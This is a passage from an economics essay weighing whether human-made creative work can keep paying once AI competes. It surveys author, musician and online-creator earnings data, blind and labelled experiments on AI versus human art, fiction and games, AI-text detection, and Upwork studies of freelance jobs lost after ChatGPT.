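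A reader commenting on the post noted that the US population has grown more than 4.5-fold since 1900 but the number of musicians only 2.5-fold, so there are about half as many per person, even though Americans became far richer. One commenter said that live music was still a normal good, because at any given moment richer people buy more of it. Horses were also a normal good in 1880 and still are, though there are far fewer of them now. Another replied that being a normal good had not protected horses or musicians from new inventions, and that AI is a very large one.

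The musicians' history also complicates Imas's argument, because its evidence about rich households compares people at a single point in time. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell pointed out that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. Trammell's explanation is that inventors kept coming up with other things to buy.

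His own essay sets out both sides formally. Suppose a person's wellbeing is

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has and L the amount of human-made work. (The e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the elasticity.) She cares much more about machine-made goods overall, but gets tired of them as they pile up. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much she values one more unit of each, human-made work takes 9% of her spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Even a mild taste for human work could therefore come to dominate the economy.

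The result reverses if machines keep inventing things people have not yet tired of. Trammell gives the example of the original Coca-Cola, whose share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today. People still liked it, but companies kept introducing alternatives. He thinks human-made work would probably lose market share in the same way. He also expects audiences to run short of time. A person with an astonishing machine-made film to watch might turn down a decent human play even if the ticket were free.

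Imas replies that his claim is narrower than Trammell's. He says labour's share of total income may well fall, but the relational sector could still be a large part of the economy, and he believes this holds mainly for rich countries. He may be right, but most of the jobs he has in mind are in education, care, hospitality and local services, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. He answers the objection that not everyone is an artist by saying that people don't need to be Picasso; their involvement only has to make a product feel personal. A former clerk who becomes a nursery teacher may have found a good job, but it isn't creative or intellectual work.

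In the creative part of the sector, most of the gains may still go to a few superstars. Imas expects demand for human-made goods to keep growing because people want things that others want and cannot have. Adler gives a similar reason for why fans gather around a few artists. If buyers value a painting because other people want it, they will compete for work by well-known painters, and unknown newcomers will benefit little from their work being human-made. Trammell considers it possible that labour keeps a noticeable share of income only because of a few top entertainers, while typical wages shrink relative to the economy.

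Live performance limits how much of the market stars can take. As Rosen observed, a concert is better in a medium-sized hall than in a stadium, so even a star can play to only so many people a night, and other musicians can fill the remaining rooms. This probably makes income less unequal in live music than in streaming, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Ozimek gives the number of American musicians but not their earnings. He accepts that jobs based on the human touch may pay less than workers would like, and proposes that the government top up their wages.

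## How earnings are distributed in creative work

Surveys and payment records give incomplete information about what authors, musicians and online creators earn, and much less about visual artists. The main author surveys cover incomes from 2022 or earlier, when AI had changed them little if at all. The latest Spotify data cover 2025 and may already reflect some competition from AI-made music.

### Authors

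Britain has one of the longest-running records of writers' earnings. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for writers when other people copy their work, has paid for surveys of its members since 2006. The latest, *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022), covers the 2020/21 tax year. It focuses on "primary occupation" authors, who spend at least half their working time writing. Their median earnings from self-employed writing were £7,000, and their median personal income from all sources, including salaries, was £21,479.

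Mean incomes are much higher than medians because a few people earn a great deal. Primary-occupation authors had a mean personal income of £46,783, more than double the median. Even among the 19% whose whole income came from writing, the mean was £31,818 and the median £16,000. Across all respondents, including occasional writers, the top 10% received 47% of personal earnings.

Of about 60,000 authors, 2,759 replied to the survey, and the £7,000 figure comes from only 588 of them. Over a third of those who gave their age were 65 or older. The Bookseller's *Write on* notes that nobody knows whether the same people answered in earlier years. The median would stay the same if every top earner's income doubled, so the article is wrong to blame the low median on the top 10%'s large share of earnings. No newer survey has replaced the figure, and Wood (2026) still quoted it in *When can writers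 quit their day job?* in November 2026.

Hildick-Smith's *U.S. Published Book Author Author Related Income 5-Year Study* (2023) surveyed about 5,700 published authors in the United States for the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. In 2022 their median income was $2,000 from books, and $5,000 including related work such as teaching, editing and journalism. Only 35% considered themselves full-time authors. Full-time authors had median incomes of $10,000 from books and $20,000 in total (Authors Guild, 2023).

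Both sets of medians overstate what the typical respondent earned, because Hildick-Smith left out people who earned nothing. The $2,000 median for book income covers only the 83% of respondents who had any, and nearly six in ten of all respondents earned that much or less. The median for related work was $3,805, but 56% of respondents earned nothing from it, so the median for all respondents is zero. (A headline on the same slide mistakenly gives 56% as the share who did have such income.) The incomes are also before expenses such as advertising. White authors spent an average of $7,658 on marketing in 2022, though a few heavy spenders probably account for much of that.

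Authors' earnings vary widely by genre. Full-time romance authors earned a median of $31,725 from their books, compared with $5,000 for full-time authors of literary fiction. Romance is also the genre self-published novelists choose most often, which makes it one of the easier genres to enter without a publisher.

Earnings vary widely among self-published authors. In a 2025 Written Word Media survey of 1,346 of them, 44% earned $100 a month or less and 8% earned more than $10,000 a month, according to Breed's *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says*. Breed, who founded an online forum for writers, warns that the respondents chose to take part and that the figures do not show what they spent to earn the money.

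### Visual artists, musicians and online creators

The data on visual artists are older, and Cuntz (2018) reviews them in *Creators' Income Situation in the Digital Age*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. A 2011 British survey put designers' median earnings above the national average. Photographers' household income was also above average, but that includes their partners' earnings. Older studies of artists of all kinds mostly found that they earned 7 to 15% less than other workers, though a 1986 study of US census data concluded that the starving artist was a myth. On 99designs, a website where clients run design contests, a small group of designers won most contests and many never won one.

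The best records of musicians' earnings come from Spotify, which paid out more than $11 billion in royalties in 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) reports that 303,200 artists generated more than $1,000 that year, 81,100 generated more than $10,000, and 13,800 generated more than $100,000. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track. The payout averages roughly $850 per uploader, but only 2.3% of uploaders generated more than $1,000, so the typical uploader got very little.

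Spotify prefers to count only artists who are professionals or trying to be, a group it estimates at 250,000. It bases this on the roughly 288,000 artists who have released at least ten songs and average 10,000 or more monthly listeners, and the 218,000 who listed a concert in 2025. The 81,100 artists who earned more than $10,000 are 0.6% of all uploaders but 32% of this group. For someone thinking of starting in music, 32% is too optimistic, because the group leaves out most people who tried and never found an audience.

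Counting each artist at the minimum for their earnings bracket, the 1,540 artists who generated more than $1 million on Spotify accounted for about $2.9 billion, a quarter of all payouts, so their true share must be higher. Spotify's *The Takeaways* says that payouts are not concentrated among a few superstars, because independent artists and labels generate about half of them. But independence describes who releases the music, and an independent artist can be a star.

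Musicians also receive only part of the royalties their music generates, because labels, distributors and publishers take their share first and band members split the rest. Suppose a four-piece band generates $100,000 on Spotify. The company estimates that artists at that level generate about three times as much across all streaming services, which would be about $300,000. If 30% of that reaches the band, each member gets about $22,500 before tax. They may earn more from concerts, which these data do not cover.

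Many online creators sell subscriptions through the website Patreon. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, bought earnings data from the company for March 2018, 2021 and 2024. They studied creators who used only one social network, or only Patreon. Median earnings ranged from $46 a month on Twitch to $72 on Twitter/X, and mean earnings ranged from $149 on Facebook to $373 on Twitter/X. On Twitter/X, three quarters of creators earned $215 or less in the month, while the top earner made $169,106.

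These medians would be even lower if the researchers had included people who earned under $10 a month. But they also left out creators who use several networks, who may well be more professional, and they had to estimate earnings for creators who keep them private, which bigger earners do more often. Patreon is a side income for most creators, who may also earn from advertising and sponsors, so the data do not show how many could live on their work.

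### Second jobs, unpaid hours and family support

Many creative workers live partly on income from outside their creative work. Cuntz explains why with a model by the economist David Throsby. The artist in the model values time for art more than extra pay, so she takes other work only until she has covered her basic needs and spends the remaining hours on art, however badly it pays. If she needs $24,000 a year and teaches for $30 an hour, she teaches 800 hours. If the rate rises to $40, she teaches 600 hours and spends the other 200 on art. Cuntz reports that most studies support the model.

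Artists earn much less from their art than their total income suggests. In the UK survey, authors whose main occupation was writing had a median household income of £45,000, but writing supplied only about 16% of it. In the American survey, writing and related work made up 37% of authors' own income.

Annual figures also don't show how many hours authors work. If a British author works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks and spends half that time writing, the minimum for the primary-occupation group, she writes for 960 hours a year. Earning £7,000 for that writing is £7.29 an hour, below the April 2022 minimum wage of £9.50. If she writes full time for the same money, she earns £3.65 an hour.

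Family money helps newcomers through the low-paid first years, but it is unevenly spread. Thomas and colleagues found that women, Black and mixed-race authors, and the youngest and oldest authors earned less from writing and were also less likely to have a higher-earning household to support them. People with support can accept low fees, which probably pushes down what others can charge.

Displaced workers are at a disadvantage in this system because they have just lost the kind of job that supports an artist financially. Some people are moving from creative work into other jobs. One respondent to the UK survey, who had worked in publishing since 1993 and written more than a hundred books, was about to start a job in insurance.

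### What the last fall in costs did

Digital technology made creative work much cheaper to produce and sell long before generative AI. According to figures Cuntz cites, releasing a new artist's album used to cost about $1 million. Musicians can now record on a computer with a cheap microphone and put a song on iTunes for about ten dollars. Chris Anderson based his long-tail prediction about obscure artists on the unlimited shelf space of online shops.

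The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel gave a different reason to expect gains, which they called the random long tail. Nobody knows in advance which works people will like. Suppose one album in fifty is good enough to be a hit. If record companies can afford to release 100 albums a year, listeners get two good ones. If costs fall and 1,000 come out, they get twenty. Waldfogel calls the result a golden age for consumers. He found that releases had increased in music, books, film and television while quality, as measured by use and ratings, held steady or improved.

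Musicians may not benefit when more good albums are made. If listeners spend no more in total than before, twenty good albums split the money that once went to two.

Cuntz tested whether creators had become worse off. He mainly used the Luxembourg Income Study, which combines national household surveys from several countries. At each tenth of the income distribution, he compared how incomes had changed since about 2000 for creators' households and for the whole population. He also used German insurance records for self-employed artists, a European survey of people's values and a survey of US arts graduates. Creators had lost less than other people or had gained relative to them. He concluded that the data do not support the idea that the internet had systematically worsened creators' incomes. Those incomes became more unequal in some countries but not in others.

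Cuntz's study deserves more weight than any single survey of authors because it covers several countries and uses national surveys, which sample the whole population instead of relying on members of a writers' organisation to volunteer. But it is weaker evidence that people could live on creative work. Cuntz counted architects, advertisers and IT developers as creators, and household income includes a partner's salary. People who gave up on the arts no longer appear in the data as creators. Creators' relative income can also rise while they get poorer, for example if they lose 2% while everyone else loses 5%.

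Cuntz had expected creators to do well because computers took over routine tasks and made creative skills more valuable. That reason is weaker now that AI can write songs.

### More earners, more livings and the top share

People arguing about whether the internet helped artists often mix up three claims: that more people earn something, that more people earn a living, and that the top earners take a larger share of the income. Each can be true without the others. Suppose 1,000 people sell songs and 100 of them make a living. Later, 5,000 people sell songs and 150 make a living. Five times as many people earn something and 50% more earn a living, but the proportion of sellers who earn a living has fallen from 10% to 3%. The top earners' share of the income could have risen or fallen.

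More people now earn something from creative work. The number of artists who generated over $1,000 on Spotify rose from 91,200 in 2017 to 303,200 in 2025, and about half of those who uploaded music in 2025 were doing so for the first time. Newcomers can also lower the median income even when established writers earn more. Publishers Weekly's *Breaking Down Financial Woes for Writers* (2019) reports that American authors who had been publishing since 2013 raised their median writing-related income from $6,250 to $8,170 by 2017, but including newer authors brought the median down to $6,080. The established authors' book income fell from $3,900 to $3,100, but they made up for it with other work.

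The number of artists who generated over $100,000 on Spotify rose from 4,300 in 2017 to 13,800 in 2025, and eight in ten of those who first passed that level in 2022 have stayed above it. The number of musicians who make a living has probably grown much less, because prices rose and part of the Spotify money replaced income from CDs and downloads. According to Spotify (2026), the 100,000th-ranked artist generated about $350 in 2015 and more than $7,300 in 2025, which is still not a living.

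Earning a living as an author in Britain seems to have become harder. Thomas and colleagues report that the share of primary-occupation authors whose whole income came from writing fell from 40% in 2006 to 28% in 2018 and 19% in 2022. They leave out the 2013 figure, which Queen Mary University of London's *Report finds authors are increasingly on the bread line* gives as 11.5%. With that figure included, the share falls, rises and falls again, which looks at least partly like a difference between samples. Median earnings are more convincing evidence because they fell in every survey. In 2021 prices, they were £17,608 in 2006, £12,455 in 2014, £11,329 in 2018 and £7,000 in 2022. More than a quarter of the last drop came in the pandemic year.

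Earnings trends among American authors were more mixed. Full-time authors' median income from all writing-related work fell from $25,000 in 2009 to $20,300 in 2017 and $20,000 in 2022. But among full-time self-published authors who had been publishing since at least 2018, the median rose from $13,700 in 2018 to $24,000 in 2022. This group excludes authors who quit, so its median overstates a beginner's prospects. Self-published authors' income doubled between 2013 and 2017 but was still 58% below that of traditionally published authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Guild Report Finds More Declines in Author Earnings*. Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023) reports that median book income for all authors in the 2023 survey rose 9% after inflation between 2018 and 2022, and that full-time authors accounted for the whole increase.

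Whether top earners are taking a larger share depends on the market and on how researchers measure it. CREATe's *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2018* (2019) put the top 10% of British writers at about 70% of total earnings, against 47% in the 2022 survey. The share is unlikely to have fallen that far in four years. The 2022 figure covers all personal income, including salaries from second jobs, while the earlier one may cover only income from writing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, is a more consistent measure. For the writing income of authors whose primary occupation is writing, it rose from 0.63 in 2004/05 to 0.71 in 2016/17 and was 0.70 in 2020/21.

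The number of artists above $10 million in Spotify royalties grew by 700% between 2017 and 2025, while the number above $1,000 grew by 230%. This difference doesn't show that the top is pulling away. In 2017, only about ten artists were above $10 million and about forty more were between $5 million and $10 million, so a general rise in royalties was bound to multiply the number at the top. It is better to compare artists at the same rank in both years. The 2017 royalties in this table are estimates that assume the number of artists falls smoothly between the levels Spotify publishes.

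| Artist's rank on Spotify | Royalties in 2017 (estimated) | Royalties in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | $3.6 million | $10 million | 2.8-fold |
| 1,540th | $290,000 | $1 million | 3.5-fold |
| 13,800th | $20,500 | $100,000 | 4.9-fold |
| 81,100th | $1,220 | $10,000 | 8.2-fold |

The 80th-ranked artist earned about 170 times as much as the 13,800th in 2017 and 100 times as much in 2025, so earnings have become more equal among successful musicians. The typical musician has not necessarily caught up, because the number of uploaders has grown and the top 13,800 are now a smaller share of them.

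Patreon earnings became more unequal among creators from most social networks. Strauss and colleagues describe the distribution with a power law, in which the number of creators earning an amount x is proportional to 1/x^α. A lower α means more inequality. For Instagram creators, α fell from around 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. At 2.1, about 13 creators earn over $100 a month for each one who earns over $1,000, and at 1.84 about seven do. The value of α also fell for creators on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook, but it rose for those on Twitter/X between 2021 and 2024.

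The researchers suspect that recommendation algorithms are partly responsible, because they show people what is already popular. In their model, each view goes to a random creator with probability γ, and otherwise goes to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. This gives

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The model gives an α of 2 even if no views go to creators at random (γ = 0), so it alone cannot explain the values of 1.84 on Instagram or 1.8 on YouTube. Popular creators may also be better at turning viewers into paying subscribers. If a creator with 16 times the audience earns 32 times as much, an exponent of 2 for attention becomes 1.8 for earnings. Strauss and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

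Inequality among artists was already rising before the internet could have had much effect. Cuntz cites a study of US census data from 1940 to 2000, in which inequality grew faster among artists than in comparison groups. Ormerod, in *The economics of superstars*, also thinks the internet intensified an older pattern. But among a small group of Dutch visual-art graduates, differences in hours and pay narrowed between 1980 and 1996.

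## Experiments on human-made and AI-made content

Most records of creative earnings come from years when AI had barely begun to compete, so they cannot show whether buyers will keep paying people once AI can make something similar. Experiments test this more directly. In a blind test, people judge works without knowing who made them. In a label test, researchers show everyone the same work but tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did, so any difference in their answers must come from the label. The human-made premium is the extra amount buyers pay because they know a person made a work. If this premium were large enough, creative workers could make a living even if people preferred the AI's work in every blind test.

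### Blind tests

The best-known blind test of poetry is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024). Their readers did slightly worse than chance at guessing whether a famous poet or ChatGPT had written a poem. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as how beautiful or moving they were. Five were by poets ranging from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in the style of other poets. Some participants were told that poets had written the poems, some that an AI had, and 230 were told nothing about who wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed the ratings of those 230 and found that they had rated the AI poems higher. They were also 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on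 a seven-point scale of how good it was.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He may be right about the poems, but sales depend on what ordinary readers think of them.

A larger test with pictures had a similar result. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and more than 11,000 people guessed which were which. The median score was 60%. Chen and colleagues found that respondents thought a person had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while other respondents thought so of the same pictures 55% of the time. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those thought a person had made it.

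Such results depend on which works the organisers choose. The blogger used well-regarded human pictures and dropped AI images with obvious defects. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, viewers preferred AI pictures to human ones. But *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports a preference for human pictures among 102 people who chose between two pictures at a time.

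The most detailed test of fiction is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers from leading US creative writing programmes, and three AI models, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. For each of 30 of these authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on everything the author had published. 28 readers with the same training as the writers, and 516 college-educated general readers, compared human and AI excerpts in pairs without knowing which was which.

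The researchers report odds ratios, which here divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that she picks the human one. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI wins, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The square makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 5.42, the study's largest for writing quality, means that the AI won 70% of comparisons. The same conversion gives the other shares for writing quality:

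| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in creative writing | about 27% | 58% |
| College-educated general readers | about 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, trained readers clearly preferred the human writers, while general readers already leaned towards the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged, excluding the work of turning that text into a book. The task probably favoured the fine-tuned model, because the human writers had to imitate somebody else's voice. The results are therefore more relevant to ghostwriting, series fiction and advertising copy than to novelists with a style of their own. But newcomers are more likely to find paid work in those first three fields.

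The economists Conlon and Schwardmann have since run a blind test with real money, reported in *Creative destruction* (2026). They recruited 296 people online and had each design three small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They also recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators. For comparison, a language model wrote a one-paragraph idea for a game and the same coding agent built it without human involvement.

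Consumers then stated the most they would pay to play a game for a minute instead of the plain version the designer had started from. The computer drew a random price between $0 and $1, and if it was below a consumer's stated maximum, she paid that price and got the game. Stating her true maximum was her best strategy, because if she understated it, she might miss a game at a price she was willing to pay. The designers earned the maximum their consumers stated.

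In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. In a later study with 549 new consumers, the professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Consumers also rated the AI's games as more creative. The researchers did not let the AI test or revise its games, but gave the human designers three rounds of changes. Although there were hundreds of human designers, their best games did not beat the AI's best.

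The designers overrated their games relative to the AI's. Before they saw the AI's idea, the amateurs expected their own games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more. Workers who overrate themselves in this way may stay too long in a shrinking occupation or enter one that cannot support them. The designers also liked the work, and more than 80% were willing to pay to have their game on a public website. This supports the entry models' assumption that people will accept less money for creative work.

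### Labels, ratings and spending

Human creators do much better in experiments that label work as human-made or AI-made. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six such experiments with 2,965 people, in which the labels on pictures were assigned at random. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, and the AI label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. The label most affected how expensive the images seemed, lowering that rating by 0.45 points. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the images apart without the labels. In the last experiment, participants estimated a painting's value 62% lower when they thought an AI had made it.

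Horton and colleagues also found that comparison with AI can help human artists. People rated a painting labeled as human-made 4.85 out of 7 for creativity after seeing one labeled as AI-made, and 4.62 after seeing another labeled as human-made. But their price estimates barely changed, from $148 to $153.

In March 2023, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported that disclosing AI's involvement in written work had no meaningful effect on readers' evaluations. They kept testing, and after 16 experiments with 27,000 people they concluded that disclosure lowers evaluations of creative writing by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. They tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the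 penalty. The last experiment ran in June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

People seem to value having a human mind behind creative work. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five experiments with more than 1,500 people. In one, museum visitors looked at AI-made scenes of suffering, such as miners and survivors of disasters, and half were told that a human artist had painted the scenes. The researchers expected the other half to feel less awe and therefore less empathy. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports a similar split among music listeners, who enjoy and even prefer AI-generated songs until they learn that AI made them.

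Participants didn't have to spend any money when they gave these ratings. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey of 70 students, 73% said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to pay either, so their answers may overstate what they would actually spend.

In December 2024, Abel and Johnson (2025, *AI Bias for Creative Writing*) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that an AI had. Participants were then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but both groups offered about 18 cents, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and almost the same amount of time. Even the 37%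 who said they would pay more for human writing offered no more for it.

This result is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in rating predicts an offer only about 1.3 cents lower. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about two cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in offers that small. It rules out a large premium for human-made work in the case of this story, but not a premium of 5 or 10%.

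Conlon and Schwardmann tested labels too, and found no premium for human-made games either. Consumers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The margin of error on that 0.8-cent difference is about six cents, so the human label could have been worth up to about seven cents, just enough to cancel the AI's lead. The label may also have been too weak to test whether consumers prefer handmade things, because it described the designer as a participant "who worked with an AI".

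Other studies use auctions with real money. A laboratory study by Lane, Pickard and Walker (2025) reports "consumer indifference between human and AI production" in its title. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger online study, describes auctions of art prints and mugs with haiku on them. Participants have £12 to spend, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The researchers expected the AI label to lower bids and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence.

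Whether even a real premium could support a creative worker depends on what the AI alternative costs. If a buyer values the human version at v_H and the AI version at v_AI, and can get the AI version for p_AI, the most she will pay for the human version is

$$p_{H} = p_{AI} + (v_{H} - v_{AI})$$

Suppose a café owner thinks an AI-made poster is worth $50 to her business, and that the same poster would be worth 20% more, or $60, if a person had made it. If the AI poster costs $1, she will pay a person at most $11. A designer who needs $30 an hour would have to finish it in 22 minutes. If the 62% discount for AI-made work in Horton and colleagues' stated valuations carried over to actual spending, the human poster would be worth about $132 to her and the designer could charge $83, enough for nearly three hours' work. Whether the designer gets the job therefore depends heavily on whether people's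 stated valuations match their real ones.

The payment experiments tested private decisions involving cents and minutes, so they may miss people who buy human-made work partly to be seen doing so, or because they already follow the artist. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply best to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, and are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. But displaced workers would start without fans, so experiments with unknown designers fit their position fairly well.

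### Newcomers and skilled creators

People who want to change occupation may hope that AI will make up for their inexperience. Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) describes an online experiment in which some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model. Evaluators found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than the others, and the less creative writers gained most. However, the AI-assisted stories were more alike than those people wrote alone.

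Later work mostly supports both findings but adds some conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 review, describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser of creative work, and notes that the gains depend on employees' skill. In the computer-game experiment, everyone worked with the same coding agent, and professionals still made better games than amateurs, though only by about 0.13 standard deviations on an index of quality. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much larger the gap would otherwise have been. Watching the AI design a game also made people's own later games more fun, more creative and more polished, but consumers did not offer significantly more money for them.

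A smaller gap in quality helps newcomers get work but makes it harder for anyone to charge much. Suppose an experienced illustrator's picture is worth $100 to a client and a beginner's is worth $60. The beginner gets the job only if she charges over $40 less. If AI raises the two values to $110 and $100, she needs to charge only a little over $10 less. Clients will hire more beginners, who gain at this stage, and experienced illustrators will have to cut their prices to compete.

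But the client can also leave out the illustrator and directly buy the AI skill that helps beginners catch up. If AI alone can make a picture worth $95 for $1, the beginner can charge at most $6 and the experienced illustrator at most $16. The beginner's prospects therefore depend more on how much she adds to what AI can do without her than on how far she has caught up with the expert. In the game experiment, both amateurs and professionals made the result worse on average.

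Similarity between works lowers prices further. Language models tend to produce likely continuations, so people who ask them for ideas often get similar ones. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* calls this narrowing "Semantic Space Collapse". A reader who has just finished one story has little use for five more like it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while the range of stories shrinks. Writers who avoid AI could benefit by being different, but that would be hard for displaced workers who depend on it to reach a professional standard.

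The experiments provide little evidence of how much buyers mind sameness, because each person saw only a few works. Consumers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study valued at most four games each, so they had no time to tire of the AI's style. The AI's advantage might shrink over months of reading or playing.

### Proving that a person made it

Any premium for human work also depends on buyers' trust in the label, since they cannot check it. In the game experiment, consumers who saw no labels estimated a 59% chance that a person had designed the AI's games and a 58% chance for the human-designed games.

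Software can detect some AI writing, but it can miss most text from fine-tuned models. In tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram, one of the best detectors, recognised 97% of excerpts from models given only instructions and examples, but just 3% of those from fine-tuned models. If a publisher received 1,000 manuscripts, 300 of them written by fine-tuned AI, the detector would catch nine at that rate. Of the 991 left, 291 (29%) would be AI-written, so the publisher could not honestly label them all human-made. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette pulled a horror novel from its catalogue over concerns that AI had helped write it, according to ProMarket.

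If buyers pay more for human work, sellers also have a reason to lie, since the easiest way to earn the premium is to label AI work as human-made. The lie is easier to believe because people tend to assume that a person made whatever they like best. Suppose a reader would pay $6 for a human-written story and $5 for an AI-written one. If she suspects that half the stories labeled as human are fakes, the label adds only 50 cents to what she will pay, so honest writers lose half the premium. Few writers would pay for an independent check of who wrote their work unless buyers knew about it and trusted it.

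Newcomers who disclose that they used AI to catch up also give up much of the premium for human-made work. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, people valued a painting by an artist working with AI at about $127 less than one by an artist working alone, though $30 more than one by AI alone. A former office worker who relies on AI to produce work of professional quality could hide her use of it, but she would risk her reputation.

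Horton and colleagues suggest selling human-made and AI-made work in separate markets and giving AI-made images their own name, such as "synthography". That would help only if somebody checked what entered each market. Artists can already prove that their work is human-made by working in front of the buyer, as portrait painters at fairs and musicians in bars do, but that limits them to customers they can meet in person.

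## Evidence from online freelance platforms

Clients on freelance platforms need work such as logos and product descriptions for their businesses, whereas participants in the experiments only judged a few works. Since 2022, clients have been able to get this work from AI instead of a person. On a platform such as Upwork, a client posts a job description and a budget, freelancers bid, and the client hires one of them or nobody.

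Freelance platforms should show the effects of AI early, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains. Jobs are short and contracts are flexible, so a client who starts using ChatGPT for product descriptions can stop posting that job. A company with a staff writer reacts more slowly, because her contract is harder to change and she also answers emails, attends meetings and deals with customers. Platforms also publish job postings and freelancers' work histories, so researchers do not have to wait for national surveys. Displaced workers are also likely to try platforms first, because they can open a profile without persuading an employer to hire them.

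### Jobs and earnings after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who sold writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Relative to the comparison group, writers' new jobs fell by 2.0% and their monthly earnings on the platform fell by 5.2%.

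A separate estimate covers freelancers in design, image editing and art, who faced new competition after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and a rival, Midjourney, followed in July. Their jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%, almost exactly as much as the writers' did later. Both declines were still growing six to eight months after the releases, according to Brookings.

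These percentages probably understate the losses. Most freelancers start no new job in most months, and an ordinary logarithm cannot handle zeros, so the researchers converted jobs and earnings to a scale called the inverse hyperbolic sine:

$$\text{asinh}(y) = \ln\left(y + \sqrt{y^2+1}\right)$$

A drop of 0.02 on this scale means a fall of about 2% for people with many jobs, but a much larger percentage fall for people who mostly have no jobs or one. Hui and colleagues also report that the chance of a writer starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of the earlier rate, and that writers who still found work took 4.7% fewer jobs. If 120 out of 1,000 writers used to find work each month and took two jobs each, they took 240 jobs in all. After the decline, 108 writers would take about 1.9 jobs each, or about 206 in all, a fall of 14%.

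The earnings figure has the same problem, and it would have been different if the researchers had measured earnings in cents instead of dollars. It is also less certain than the jobs figure. When the researchers left out the controls for past earnings, past jobs and client ratings, the estimated fall in writers' earnings shrank to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job postings rather than tracking individual freelancers. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to work they considered harder to automate. After image generators arrived, postings for image work fell by 17%.

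The 2024 working paper of *Who Is AI Replacing?* uses almost 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. The researchers grouped the postings by the skills that clients asked for, and used data entry, video services and audio services as the comparison. Relative to these, postings fell by 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, 18% for graphic design, 16% for 3D modelling and 10% for engineering. Postings fell most for the types of work that people increasingly searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".

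### Why postings fell more than earnings

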